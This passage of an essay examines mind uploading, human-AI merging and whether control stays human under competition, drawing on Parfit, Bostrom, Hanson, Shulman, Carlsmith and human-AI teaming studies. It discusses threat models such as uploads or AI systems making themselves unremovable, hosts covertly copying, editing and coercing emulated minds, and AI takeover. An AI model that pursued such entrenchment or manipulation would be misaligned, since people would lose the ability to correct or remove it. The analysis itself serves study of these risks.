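The philosopher Susan Schneider is more pessimistic. In *Artificial You* (2019) she discusses a science-fiction story in which a dying man has his mind copied into an artificial body. The copy leaves to enjoy its new life, and the man finds that he is still dying. Schneider argues that a person, like any other physical object, follows a continuous path through space and time, whereas an upload starts somewhere else from transmitted information. She also rejects the popular idea that the mind is the brain's software. She argues that a program is abstract, like an equation, and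 can exist in many places at once, while a mind is a particular thing that has experiences and causes events.

Schneider thinks gradual uploading raises the same problems, although it seems to answer her point about continuity because Dave never leaves his chair. The information in each new part is copied, and technicians could use the same information to build a second set of parts. There would then be two candidates for being Dave.

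Derek Parfit thought disputes like this give survival too much importance. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body, and both patients waking with his memories and character. They can't both be Parfit, because they are two people. Yet each has everything Parfit would have had if only one half had survived the operation, and the survival of both halves can hardly be as bad as death. He concluded that what matters is the continuation of memories, intentions and character, even when the result is not strictly the same person. On this view, a politician who wanted her projects to continue could be satisfied with an upload without settling whether it was her.

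Most philosophers with an opinion on uploading think it is fatal. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, roughly 1,000 professional philosophers answered a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Of these, 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that this is death, and 27.5% towards survival. Roughly 1,600 answered a related question about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter, with 40% favouring death and 35% survival. Both procedures copy the person, so the difference suggests that some philosophers object more to the computer than to the copying. The comparison is rough because fewer people answered the question about uploading.

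People who practise biostasis, the preservation of bodies for possible future revival, are more hopeful. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) questioned 22 of them in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*. Sixteen (73%) at least leaned towards regarding emulation as genuine revival, five (23%) leaned the other way and one was unsure. The group is tiny and has an obvious reason to hope that revival is possible.

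Asking uploads whether they had survived would not help answer the question. One of the practitioners remarked that a faithful emulation of an uploading enthusiast would remain enthusiastic, while a faithful emulation of a sceptic would be distressed to learn what it was. If mainly optimists choose to upload, a future society of uploads might agree almost unanimously that they had survived, but their agreement would be evidence only of who had volunteered.

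### Could an upload be conscious?

All these arguments assume that DigiDave has a mind. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, argue that no computer can be conscious. They think experience begins with being a living body, which must constantly maintain itself to stay alive. In their view, pain and pleasure can matter to an organism because it can die. A computer model can represent this self-maintenance, but it does not have to keep itself alive. If they are right, even a perfect model of a brain would only imitate a conscious person.

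Chalmers's thought experiment about gradual replacement is a problem for this view. Suppose Dave's neurons are replaced one by one with devices that do exactly the same job. He behaves as he always has and says the sunset looks as red as ever. If his experience disappears along the way, either it vanishes when a single neuron is replaced, or it fades slowly while he sincerely reports that nothing has changed. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that the experience would remain. Someone who shares Bekkers and Ciaunica's view could accept that it fades, since people are sometimes badly wrong about their own minds, although not usually about whether they are having any experiences at all.

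Bekkers and Ciaunica's conclusion depends on a theory in which experience is fundamental and only living things can be subjects of it. They acknowledge that we cannot choose between this theory and its rivals by observation alone, so their argument is a reason for doubt more than a proof. But when Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds*, the median estimate was a 90% chance that a computer system could have experiences. The experts considered brain simulations the most likely kind of system to be capable of this. Caviola and Saad warn that people who take the idea seriously were probably more willing to take part.

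### The heir comparison

If Dave survives uploading, nobody has taken over from him, and a president who uploaded would still be the president. If he doesn't survive, his power has passed to someone new, as it does when an heir succeeds a dead ruler, and humans may still hold it. (Finneron-Burns would disagree, because she requires a human body.)

In some ways an upload would be better than an ordinary heir. It would remember its predecessor's promises and, at least at first, have the same aims, whereas a king's son may do neither. Voters who trusted the original would also know much more about the upload than about a new candidate.

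An heir's right to rule comes from recognition by living people, under rules that people made and can change, and not from resemblance to the last ruler. A prince who is exactly like his father has no claim to the throne if the law gives it to his sister. The existing rules are for people who are born once and die once. Without new ones, an upload that simply stayed in the original's office would be relying on resemblance alone.

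A legislature could let a senator's upload serve the rest of the term and then require it to face the voters. This would put the upload in much the same position as an heir. But the arrangement might not last. Even a dictator whom nobody can remove eventually dies, which gives the living another chance to choose, whereas an upload with backups could hold a lifetime appointment for a thousand years. By then, everyone who had agreed to the appointment would be long dead, and the upload might have spent centuries influencing the rules meant to restrain it. A fixed term would prevent this only if somebody could still enforce it.

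An upload's speed would make enforcement harder. An upload running a hundred times faster than a brain would experience a four-year term as 400 years. If parliament took a week to debate one of its proposals, the upload would have almost two years of its own time to prepare a reply. Unaltered voters could still have the right to dismiss it, but they would struggle to follow what it was doing well enough to use that right. The law could limit how fast uploaded officials run, but a country might be reluctant to keep the limit if its rivals had none.

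Copying is an even greater difficulty for the comparison. Suppose a president's scan produces five uploads. All five remember winning the election, and none resembles the president more than the others do. After a few weeks of different experiences, they may disagree about policy. If the scan was nondestructive, the president is also still alive, and an heir who takes the throne from a living ruler is usually called a usurper. The law could give the office to the copy that started running first, as some monarchies gave the throne to the eldest son. That would be arbitrary, but it could work if people could tell which copy was which. (They would also have to decide whether every copy gets a vote.)

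An upload's power would resemble an heir's as long as living people had granted that power and could still take it back. If the upload made itself impossible to remove, it would be more like a founder who never dies, even if a law had first put it in office.

### An emulation without experiences

Suppose Bekkers and Ciaunica are right, and an emulation of a finance minister has no experiences but decides every question exactly as she would have. It is not strictly an upload, because it has no mind, but it might still preserve her control.

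A will is the closest familiar example. A dead woman's house goes to her niece because the woman wanted it to while she was alive. The emulation would do much more than a will, since it could respond to events that the minister never imagined. Its decisions would still depend on a human's judgment and wishes, in the sense that a minister with different convictions would have left a different emulation.

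But the emulation would be based only on what she was like when her brain was scanned. Had she lived, she would have grown older, met new people and perhaps changed her mind about public debt. The emulation can make the decisions she would have made in its position with the same information. But it can't have the experiences she would have had outside the computer, so over time it will become a less reliable guide to what she would have come to think.

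Citizens would get the same budget from an emulation of their finance minister whether or not the emulation was conscious. But if wanting something requires experience, an unconscious emulation wouldn't want that budget. The minister's influence would have outlived her, but nobody in the ministry would be exercising control. Societies already allow the dead some influence. Courts enforce wills, but many legal systems limit how long the dead can tie up property, and living people can change those laws. A government of unconscious emulations could be acceptable on similar terms if conscious people could overrule it, because they would then not be bound by the preferences of the dead.

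Functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does, would disagree. They would say the emulation has judgments and wants of its own because it has states that function as the minister's do. On that view, it could exercise control, and the remaining question would be whether it was human.

The example also assumes perfect accuracy, which would be very hard to confirm. A language model trained on the minister's papers might match her decisions in every case her staff thought to test. But large decisions often concern unprecedented situations, such as a new kind of weapon or the collapse of an ally. A simulation is most likely to go wrong in these situations, as with the diary and the childhood memory. Anyone who claimed to be continuing a dead minister's policies through such a model could be attributing other people's decisions to her.

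### The host problem

An upload runs on a computer, and the computer's operator may be able to pause the upload, copy it, or read and change its thoughts. An upload could therefore be conscious, count as human by most people's standards and legally hold office, and still have no power of its own.

Bradley and Saad tell a story about the mistreatment of AI systems that also shows how completely a host can control a mind. In 2080, a company called OpenMind creates an emulation, Emma, from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so she is not the upload of any one person. After a great deal of adjustment, she is conscious and thinks at least as well as a normal adult.

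OpenMind wants Emma to be safe and useful. It makes her believe she has escaped into the real world and watches what she does. If it dislikes her choices, it erases her memory, alters her and tests her again. It often returns her to an earlier state in which she worked better. For much office work, she is most productive when she thinks she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a pleasant holiday. Copies of her solve parts of a problem, report their answers and then cease to exist.

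The company also changes what she wants. When she begins to think that humans should not dominate AI systems, it deletes the belief. It makes her strongly averse to reflecting on her values, and arranges her learning so that the values it has chosen feel authentic to her. She cannot vote, own property or sign a contract. At one stage she experiences about ten million years in less than two calendar years, but the speed gives her no advantage because OpenMind decides what happens to her throughout. At the end, the company offers her for sale, with special editions for armies and totalitarian governments.

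Bradley and Saad do not claim that a typical emulation would be treated this way, and a famous politician's upload would have lawyers, supporters and journalists to protect it. But a host could manipulate even a protected upload in ways that would be hard to detect. Suppose an elected upload runs on the servers of a company that wants a government contract. The company secretly makes a thousand copies of her, tries a different argument on each and deletes them all. A lobbyist then presents her with the argument that worked best, and she signs. She passes the counterfactual test, because nobody has altered her and she would have refused if she had not been convinced, but the company has still obtained the signature it wanted. A lobbyist trying to persuade an ordinary president would get only a few attempts, and the president would remember the ones that failed.

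Threats could be even more effective. A host could threaten to run a copy of the upload in misery for what would feel like centuries. McKenzie and colleagues mention the danger of having one's mind run on an operating system controlled by someone with other interests, and add that this may worry people more if they believe the emulation would really be them.

All rulers depend on people who could harm them, and bodyguards have killed kings. A host can also conceal what it has done. A king can remember a guard's threat and tell someone, but a host could threaten an upload, get what it wanted and then delete the memory. The upload's assurance that it had not been coerced would therefore be weak evidence. Bradley and Saad similarly doubt that consent could justify Emma's treatment if OpenMind had engineered that consent.

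An upload could be partly protected from the people who run it. Operators in three rival countries could run the same upload with the same inputs, so that if one of them edited it, its answers would begin to differ from the others'. Any of the three could still copy it secretly. An upload that owned and guarded its own computer would be safer from hosts, but then nobody could stop it if it became a tyrant. OpenMind had a serious reason for its precautions, since a badly made Emma might have been dangerous, but whoever holds a switch that can stop an upload can also use it for blackmail. The best compromise may be to require several independent bodies, such as a court, a legislature and an outside auditor, to agree before anyone pauses or edits an uploaded official.

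It also matters who the hosts are. If they are people who can make the uploads do as they wish, humans are still in control, but those humans are the hosts. If AI systems run the data centres, a government made up entirely of uploaded humans might still be able to do only what those systems allowed.

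## Would competition leave the human part in charge?

Competition raises the most serious objection to relying on merging or uploading to keep humans in charge. Even if every upload owned its own computer and nobody could tamper with a linked person's AI system, they would still have rivals. Companies replace workers with AI systems that are cheaper or faster. The human parts of linked people and uploads may also be slow or expensive, so competition could lead to those parts being replaced too.

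A fund manager linked to an AI system might start by approving every trade. Her approval takes four seconds, while a rival's system trades in a thousandth of a second. So she lets her system make the small trades alone, then the large ones, and eventually she only reads a weekly summary. Nobody forces her to do this, but each step wins clients from slower funds. She is still human under all five membership tests, but her judgment affects almost none of the trades. Institutions could similarly come to need people less while keeping their human officials.

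### Minds that hire out their own functions

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) follows this process much further. He imagines that some people upload and copy themselves, while researchers learn to separate a mind into modules and connect modules from different minds. Uploads then begin to rent abilities, so one that needs arithmetic only for its accounts can hire an arithmetic module by the hour, and later a language module. Eventually it can hire an executive module to examine its goals and run its life. Modules built to a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which makes minds more alike. For an upload that prefers to do its own thinking, this is a harmless hobby, like knitting cardigans, but it reduces the upload's income, and uploads without such hobbies become more common over time.

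Competition could produce a rich, technologically advanced society in which nothing is conscious. Bostrom objects that nobody would be there to benefit from the wealth. He would accept a society of machines, since he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. In a second scenario the workers remain conscious, but competition leaves no room for jokes, music, friendship or games.

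Bostrom thinks people have leisure partly because they reproduce slowly and don't try to have as many children as possible, which has let economies grow faster than populations. He worries that uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and their numbers might double in days. No economy could keep up, so average income would fall until most uploads could barely afford to run. An upload that spent a tenth of its time on poetry might not be able to pay for its hardware.

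Bostrom does not predict either outcome. The most efficient minds might turn out to be roughly human, if a mathematics module works well only with the language module it developed alongside. Play might also survive as a way of showing off, as the peacock's tail does. Bostrom doubts this, because an auditor could inspect an upload's abilities directly, which would make showing off unnecessary.

### What 5 per cent a year does

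Even a small competitive advantage can eventually leave one group with almost all the wealth. Suppose two lineages start with equal wealth. Members of the first keep their leisure and make their own decisions, while members of the second give up both. As a result, the second lineage's wealth grows 5% a year relative to the first's. The second lineage is about twice as wealthy as the first after 14 years, 11 times as wealthy after 50 and 131 times as wealthy after 100. By then the first lineage holds about 0.8% of their combined wealth.

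The slower lineage may not feel poor. If its wealth has grown by 2% a year, it is seven times richer than when it started. Bostrom distinguishes between a type of being that runs out of resources and dies out, and one that survives, perhaps in undiminished numbers, with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. The slower lineage is the second type. It can buy more manufactured goods than before, but when it bids for land, energy or political influence, its rival has 131 times as much to spend.

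Starting with a large majority only delays this. If the faster lineage begins with 1% of the wealth, it has 57% after a century.

The example's weak point is its assumption that the advantage lasts a hundred years. Competitors copy successful methods, and wars and taxes reduce old fortunes. Nobody knows how much keeping a human part in charge would slow a lineage's growth. If the slower lineage fell behind by half a per cent a year, the faster one would be only 1.65 times larger after a century, and the slower one would still hold 38% of the total.

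### An economy of copies

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) tries to work out in detail what a competitive economy of brain emulations, or "ems", would be like. An employer could train one em and copy it a million times. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of the hardware they run on once employers can choose among ems made from about a thousand people. Most wages would go to the thousand most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. Most ems would be temporary copies that finish a short task and then end.

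A typical em would run a thousand times faster than a human brain, and the economy might double every few weeks. Unaltered people would live comfortably on their investments, far from the em cities, but they could not follow events there because a typical em would live through 83 years in a month.

Hanson sees much to like in this world. Ems would be recognisably human, with friends, lovers and a retirement to look forward to. They would spend their free time in beautiful virtual surroundings and need never be hungry, ill or in pain. Most would be poor, but poverty would carry less shame than it does in a rich country because their neighbours would be poor too. Their abilities would be about as exceptional as those of today's heads of state and Olympic champions. Hanson thinks that most of them would be glad to be ems, and that they would seem no stranger to us than we would to our ancestors.

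Hanson's ems keep their humanity because he assumes that brains will remain too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise them usefully, beyond a limited set of tweaks. Bostrom's modules depend on the opposite assumption, so the two disagree largely about neuroscience. When a reader suggested that employers would remove an em's self-awareness, Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain that could be cut out to do this while the rest kept working. The reader answered that people who could emulate brains would have endless subjects to experiment on. That seems right, and it suggests that Hanson's limit is temporary.

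Even if no one edited the ems, employers would still choose whom to copy. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) argues that they would choose the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with little personal life who do as they are told. Each em would then have a wholly human mind, but one that seldom questions an employer.

Hanson also assumed that AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived, which now looks wrong. In 2026 AI systems already do much skilled work, while the neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 put the first human emulation around 2125. By the time the first uploads exist, AI systems will probably do most jobs better than any human mind, however fast it runs. The uploads would then be slower and more expensive than the AI systems they compete with.

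### Copies that act as one organism

Hanson's ems often accept that a copy will end after its task. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) asks what would happen if some accepted this completely. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

Such a group could save a worker's mind at its most alert moment. For each short job, it would start a fresh copy from that moment and delete it afterwards, so that nobody worked tired or bored. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also teach a thousand copies in a thousand different ways, keep the one that learned best and delete the rest. An emulation that wanted to go on living would resist both practices.

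Some people might not resist deletion. A person who cares, as Parfit did, about the continuation of her memories and character might regard it as no worse than forgetting an evening, as long as a copy from the night before carries on. Others might accept it as soldiers accept the risk of death. There need not be many such people at first, because when wages barely cover the hardware, a modest advantage lets one group outbid the others for computers, and those who can't pay stop running.

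War could speed this up. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, but only by losing 90% of its own population in retaliation. Ordinary people would face a 90% chance of death if their side struck first. A superorganism might accept those losses because it could replace them from stored copies.

A superorganism made of one woman's copies would be human under any test that admits uploads. The human part would be in charge, because her judgments and wishes would direct the whole group, but they would stay as they were when the group saved her upload. Shulman explains that members could agree to be deleted after a limited time so that experience did not change their loyalties.

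### How chess went through three periods

Nobody can yet watch uploads compete, but people and machines have competed and cooperated at chess for decades. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, uses chess as an example in *Cyborg Periods* (2023), which divides the arrival of AI in any field into three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, a person and an AI system together outperform either one alone. In the AI period, the person's contribution is negligible or harmful. Some fields may skip the cyborg period or never reach the AI period.

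One commenter on *Cyborg Periods* suggested identifying which period a field is in by asking how best to spend $1,000 on a project. In the human period, the best plan is to spend it all on people, and in the AI period, all on AI. In the cyborg period, the best plan includes some of each, even if the price of one rises or falls tenfold.

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, lost a match to the computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later he helped start a form of chess in which each player consults a program. For some years, teams of humans and programs did very well. In 2005 two amateurs who were skilled at using chess programs won an open tournament against grandmasters with programs of their own. By 2017 a program playing alone could win such an event, with the best mixed team finishing third.

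The human contribution has shrunk in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program they like. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes how Edwards beat the Russian champion in 2017 with a twelfth move that people and programs had both overlooked. Edwards later won the 32nd world championship with only two wins, one of them through an opponent's clerical error. In the next final, 126 of the 136 games were draws and ten players shared the title. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records that the other ten games were wins against a former champion who had died during the event.

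A reader of *Cyborg Periods* objected that a person with a program can't do worse than the program alone, since the person can always play the move it recommends. Someone replied that a person who does this contributes nothing, and that a better computer would probably help the team more than the human does. The fund manager's role shrank to reading weekly summaries in the same way.

The draws are weaker evidence than they seem. Perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, so once both sides play almost perfectly, even a brilliant human idea can't produce a win. Business and war have no such limit, so a person might keep contributing there for longer, though a rival AI system would also have more room to pull ahead.

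### Does a person still improve a strong AI system?

The best-known evidence from other fields is now mostly of historical interest. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did much better than people alone (by about 0.64 standard deviations, measured as Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, was better alone (by about 0.23).

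The result depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the person was better, the team beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, while together they reached 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, while together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the AI.

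Most of those experiments used simple classifiers, as noted in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using 1,955 results from 420 papers that AI agents found and read. They found the same pattern. Teams beat people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, it mostly covers models well behind the best of December 2026.

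Some recent studies do find that people help:

- In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly alone. Working with GPT-4o raised their score by 24 percentage points and beat GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself.
- *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) found that people who made stock decisions with advice from a language model did about 10% better than the best arrangement without such teamwork.
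- Competitors in a data-science contest reported that coding agents worked better under human guidance than alone, according to the *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026).
- In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), agents collected data for training three small language models. When a person decided which data to use, the average results were at least as good as the best agent's for all three.

Results in forecasting are less encouraging. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) combined the best human's predictions about new ventures with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found no improvement. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) explains that a person's usefulness depends on both their accuracy and whether they make the same mistakes as the model. In real forecasting tests, current models did not meet the conditions for a reliable gain.

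The usual rule for averaging two unbiased forecasts shows why. If the AI is the more accurate, including the person helps only when

correlation between their errors < AI's typical error ÷ person's typical error

Suppose the person is typically wrong by 20 points and the AI by 10. Averaging in the person's forecast then helps only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.5. If their errors are completely unrelated, the best average gives the person's forecast a weight of 20%, and the typical error falls from 10 to 8.9. Now suppose the AI improves until it is typically wrong by only 2 points. The correlation must now be below 0.1, and even with unrelated errors the person's best weight is 1%, which lowers the error from 2 to 1.99. The person still helps, but few firms would pay a salary or wait an hour for an improvement of 0.01 points.

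A person who knows something the AI doesn't can be worth much more. *Networked Intelligence* (2026) argues that people add value when evidence, the authority to act or independent judgment is spread across different places, but add no accuracy when the AI has mastered a task and can see everything relevant to it. A nurse who has noticed that a patient is frightened, for example, may have evidence the AI lacks. She would lose this advantage if the AI had a camera in the room and could read faces as well as she does.

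### What closer links would change

In all these studies, people read an AI system's output and responded to it. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after getting the AI's advice. The losses came partly from people accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice, and a closer link between person and AI might reduce both. For example, a linked person who could sense how confident the system was might know when to rely on it.

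But teamwork can improve without giving the human more control. The simplest way for a linked person to avoid rejecting good advice is to accept all advice. The pair would then perform exactly as well as the AI alone, which would be a success by the standards of these studies. Only the counterfactual test would show whether the person still decided anything.

The experiments also leave out most of the pressure that competition creates. They usually compare quality and ignore the cost of the person's time. Most are short, so they can't show whether people who rely on AI for years lose the skill that made them useful. The experiments show very little about uploads. An upload has no separate human part to remove until somebody learns to divide it into modules, so it would be more useful to compare the cost of running a whole upload with the cost of an AI system that does the same job.

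### Taxes, treaties and property

People could try to change the competition, most directly by limiting copying so that no lineage can flood the labour market. Hanson says, in a passage reproduced by Econlib, that his forecast of very low wages assumes ems have not organised to avoid competing with one another. He thinks strong global coordination could restrict copying, but only with surveillance that would be hard to manage. Limiting copying also wouldn't affect linked people, who gain their advantage by handing work to AI systems.

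Bostrom rejects the idea of preventing the most competitive types from arising. Some people alive today would happily give up leisure and copy themselves, so the types already exist, and a society that stopped anyone from becoming like them would have to ban most experimentation and change. He prefers taxing minds that outsource and subsidising those that don't. In the example of the two lineages, the faster one would have to pay about 2.4% of its wealth each year to keep them equal, which is a heavy but conceivable tax.

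But a country that taxed its most productive minds would, for the same reason, fall behind one that didn't. Shulman points out that if economies doubled every few weeks, an unregulated country might soon be able to disarm the rest. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control the process for long. The singleton could be a democratic world government, an alliance, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine.

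Shulman suggests that each power could help build such an order by contributing copies of its most trusted emulation to joint inspection teams, which would search every country for violations. The teams could send only short public messages, and their hosts could return them to a saved state after each visit so that they carried no secrets home. This might make very strict treaties enforceable, but Shulman acknowledges that it would also suit a permanent tyranny. Competition might also change the emulations beyond recognition before anyone completed the system. Inspecting linked people would be harder, because their reliance on AI may leave no trace in the records.

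Property rights are a less drastic protection. Hanson expects ordinary humans to keep much of their wealth, since they would own everything from which the em economy grew. Ems who seized it would endanger the laws that protected their own savings, just as workers today would if they robbed pensioners. In his Econlib review, Caplan replies that ems would live through millennia in one calendar year. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, he calculates, the chance would be about 40% a year. That implies roughly a hundred generations a year. If generations lasted 25 years and ems ran at a thousand times human speed, there would be 40 generations a year and the annual chance would be about 18%, which makes a seizure more likely than not within four years. The 0.5% is a guess, but at such speeds even a small risk per generation becomes a large one within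 a few calendar years.

Secure property wouldn't guarantee control either. Caplan compares the humans in Hanson's world to shareholders and says they would ultimately be in charge, but Hanson told another reader to consider how much control shareholders actually have over public companies. The slower of the two lineages also ended up with under 1% of the wealth, even though nobody stole from it.

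### Keeping a place for human judgment

A law could require a human to approve certain decisions. If every fund manager had to approve every trade, none would lose clients for doing it. But such laws often protect the approver's job title more than their influence. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises the common claim that a "human in the loop" automatically ensures oversight, and calls a typical definition of the phrase too vague to mean anything in practice. The law would have to give the approver enough time and information to refuse, and someone would have to check that refusals had an effect.

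Protecting human decision-making by law is easiest where slowness is only a small disadvantage. A country can insist on human judges and juries without losing much to its neighbours, because its courts don't compete with theirs. It is hardest in financial markets and war, where a delay of seconds can decide who wins. Legal protection would therefore be weakest for some of the decisions that matter most to human control.

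Perhaps people could keep the choice of goals and give up nearly everything else. The commenter on *Cyborg Periods* who proposed the $1,000 budget added that even in the AI period, people who tell a well-aligned AI system what they want remain a valuable part of it. The fund manager could decide once a year what her fund was for, with almost no loss of speed. Someone who valued leisure could tell an AI system to compete as hard as any rival for now and save the leisure for later.

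This is the best reply to the objection, because it separates the slow work of carrying out a decision from the much smaller job of saying what it should achieve. It fails when pursuing the goals slows growth. A lineage that wants its members to have free time every week will grow more slowly than one that wants only to grow, even if both use the same AI systems and people direct both. That difference could account for the whole 5% gap, and over 99% of the wealth would end up with people who had never wanted the time off.

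## How far can values change before control stops being human?

People who never wanted time off could end up owning nearly everything and still be human under all five membership tests. Someone who feels humanity has lost something in that future probably objects to what these people want.

This suggests that whether control is human depends on the values that guide it, whatever the rulers' bodies or ancestry. Control could then stay human under an upload that cared about the things people care about, but not under a ruler with an ordinary body and utterly alien wishes. Value drift, which is change over time in what a person, lineage or society cares about, happens with or without new technology, so anyone who holds this view has to say how much drift is acceptable. One version of the view, the closeness test, requires outcomes to stay near what people value now. Another, the legitimacy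 test, allows any amount of change in values as long as it happens in an acceptable way.

### Every generation would have alarmed its ancestors

Hanson thinks the future would probably fail the closeness test even without AI. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he assumes that human cultures can vary enormously, that they have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold within about a century. At fifty times the present rate, ten years would bring as much cultural change as five centuries do now. People would live to see descendants who were more powerful than themselves and shared few of their values.

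Hanson compares this with the most dramatic fear about AI, in which a single system rapidly improves itself, takes over and kills everyone. He finds three main differences: the successors are machines, the change is faster, and a lone AI system would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. He doubts that it matters much whether the successors are machines, and he finds the assumed speed implausible. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (Quillette, 2023), he attributes the fear partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change, which ignorance makes worse.

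One reader objected that Hanson had overlooked an important difference, since all humans die in the AI story. Hanson answered that anyone who relies on this difference must be confident that human descendants would be much less likely than AIs to kill earlier generations, even if culture changed fifty times faster. Some confidence seems reasonable, because most children grow up loving people older than themselves. But that affection depends on the generations living together, and it might not survive if one generation thought a hundred times faster than the other.

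Hanson's argument is a stronger objection to the closeness test than to the fear of AI. A devout villager in 1500 would have been horrified by a city where most people never pray and nobody minds. If human control required outcomes to stay close to the villager's values, humanity lost control long ago, which hardly anyone believes. People who hate cruelty have good reason to prevent a cruel future, so a defender of the test could fairly reply that we should still protect our own values, however the villager felt about his. But this reason to want a good future doesn't support the closeness test, because humans could be in control and still choose a bad one.

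Value drift may be harmful even if people later call it progress, because they judge it by the values it gave them. In The Generalist's *Modern meditations*, Hanson says that peasant cultures once competed, but rich modern societies have merged into a single culture that faces little selection and celebrates people who change it. He thinks this culture now drifts in random or harmful directions, and gives low fertility as an example.

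### Would powerful humans want the same things?

The closeness test would be more plausible if it allowed values to go wherever people's present values would lead them after more learning and thought. The villager might have stopped fearing witches, for example, if he had known more about disease. But this only gives the future a target if different people's values would lead to roughly the same place. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks what follows if they would not. The argument runs roughly as follows:

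1. Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that value is fragile. If a future kept every human value except our dislike of repetition, it might consist of one perfect experience replayed for ever.
2. The usual explanation is that two sets of values can agree about familiar options and disagree about exotic ones. A sufficiently powerful agent can choose the exotic ones.
3. Nothing in this explanation is specific to AI. Classical utilitarians want the most happiness and negative utilitarians want the least suffering, so they mostly agree about charity. With unlimited power, the former would fill the universe with bliss, while the latter would prefer it empty.
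4. Reflection may not bring people together. Events correct our false beliefs, because predictions fail, but nothing corrects our values in the same way. This is a common reason for expecting an AI system's values to wander as it reflects, and it applies to people too.
5. So if nobody can trust an AI system with slightly different values to run the universe, nobody can trust most other people to run it either, or even themselves after reading a life-changing book.

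"Atheism" here means refusing to trust anyone else with unlimited power, and the deeper kind means trusting only one's present self with it. The argument applies especially to radically enhanced people and uploads, because they might gain enough power to reach the exotic options.

The second step needs more support than it may seem to. Suppose Ann chooses the best of many options by her own values, and Ben's ratings of those options correlate with hers at 0.9. If the ratings are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 options for Ann will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average by her ratings and about 2.9 by Ben's. With a million options, the figures rise to about 4.9 and 4.4. Ann's greater power is good for Ben as long as their ratings remain correlated. The argument works only if the correlation falls sharply among options that nobody could reach before. If it falls to zero there,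 Ben can expect Ann's choice among those options to be no better for him than a random one.

Carlsmith concedes that much more needs to be said about when and why this happens, and he does not endorse the deeper atheism. He thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than an AI system that wanted only paperclips. He is wary of asking how much we would like a universe that a particular agent had redesigned, because much of the danger comes from imagining anyone as an unchecked dictator. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because laws and rivals restrain them. On this view, the problem is more about the balance of power than about values. But he adds that a balance among several AI systems would not help people if none of the systems cared about them and people were too weak to bargain.

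Readers suggested other solutions in an online discussion of the essay, *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*. One objected that if people with different values are a threat, ordinary population growth must be bad for everyone already alive, yet doubted that anyone would be better off with a larger share of the power among 800 million people than with a smaller share among 8 billion. Another answered that growth is tolerable because most people care about one another at least a little, and that a world in which 90% of people had no conscience would be a disaster. The most useful suggestion came from a third reader, who said that what one person wants can include other people getting what they want. Ann's values would then still depend on Ben's, even among exotic options. If so, anyone enhancing a future ruler should be most careful to preserve her concern for what other people want,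 even if her tastes in everything else change completely.

People's values might converge if they reflected on them, though Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". If it is true, enhanced humans may be much safer than AI, depending on why their values would converge. If people would agree because they have similar brains and upbringings, each alteration to the brain makes agreement less certain, and a faithful upload may be safer than a radically enhanced person with a human body. If they would agree because any careful thinker would find the same reasons convincing, AI systems might come to agree with them too. In both cases, convergence would help only if the people in power actually reflected.

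The values we would converge on might also be very different from the ones we hold now. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that cast doubt on moral beliefs because evolution shaped them, and note that these arguments, if sound, call for drastic revisions to human values. A future that matched what we would want on reflection might therefore horrify us today.

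### Changing in an acceptable way

The legitimacy test assumes that values will change. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that some changes in values are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence both. She concludes that these systems should not cause illegitimate change or block legitimate change. An AI system that held everyone to the values of 2026 would fail people in the second way.

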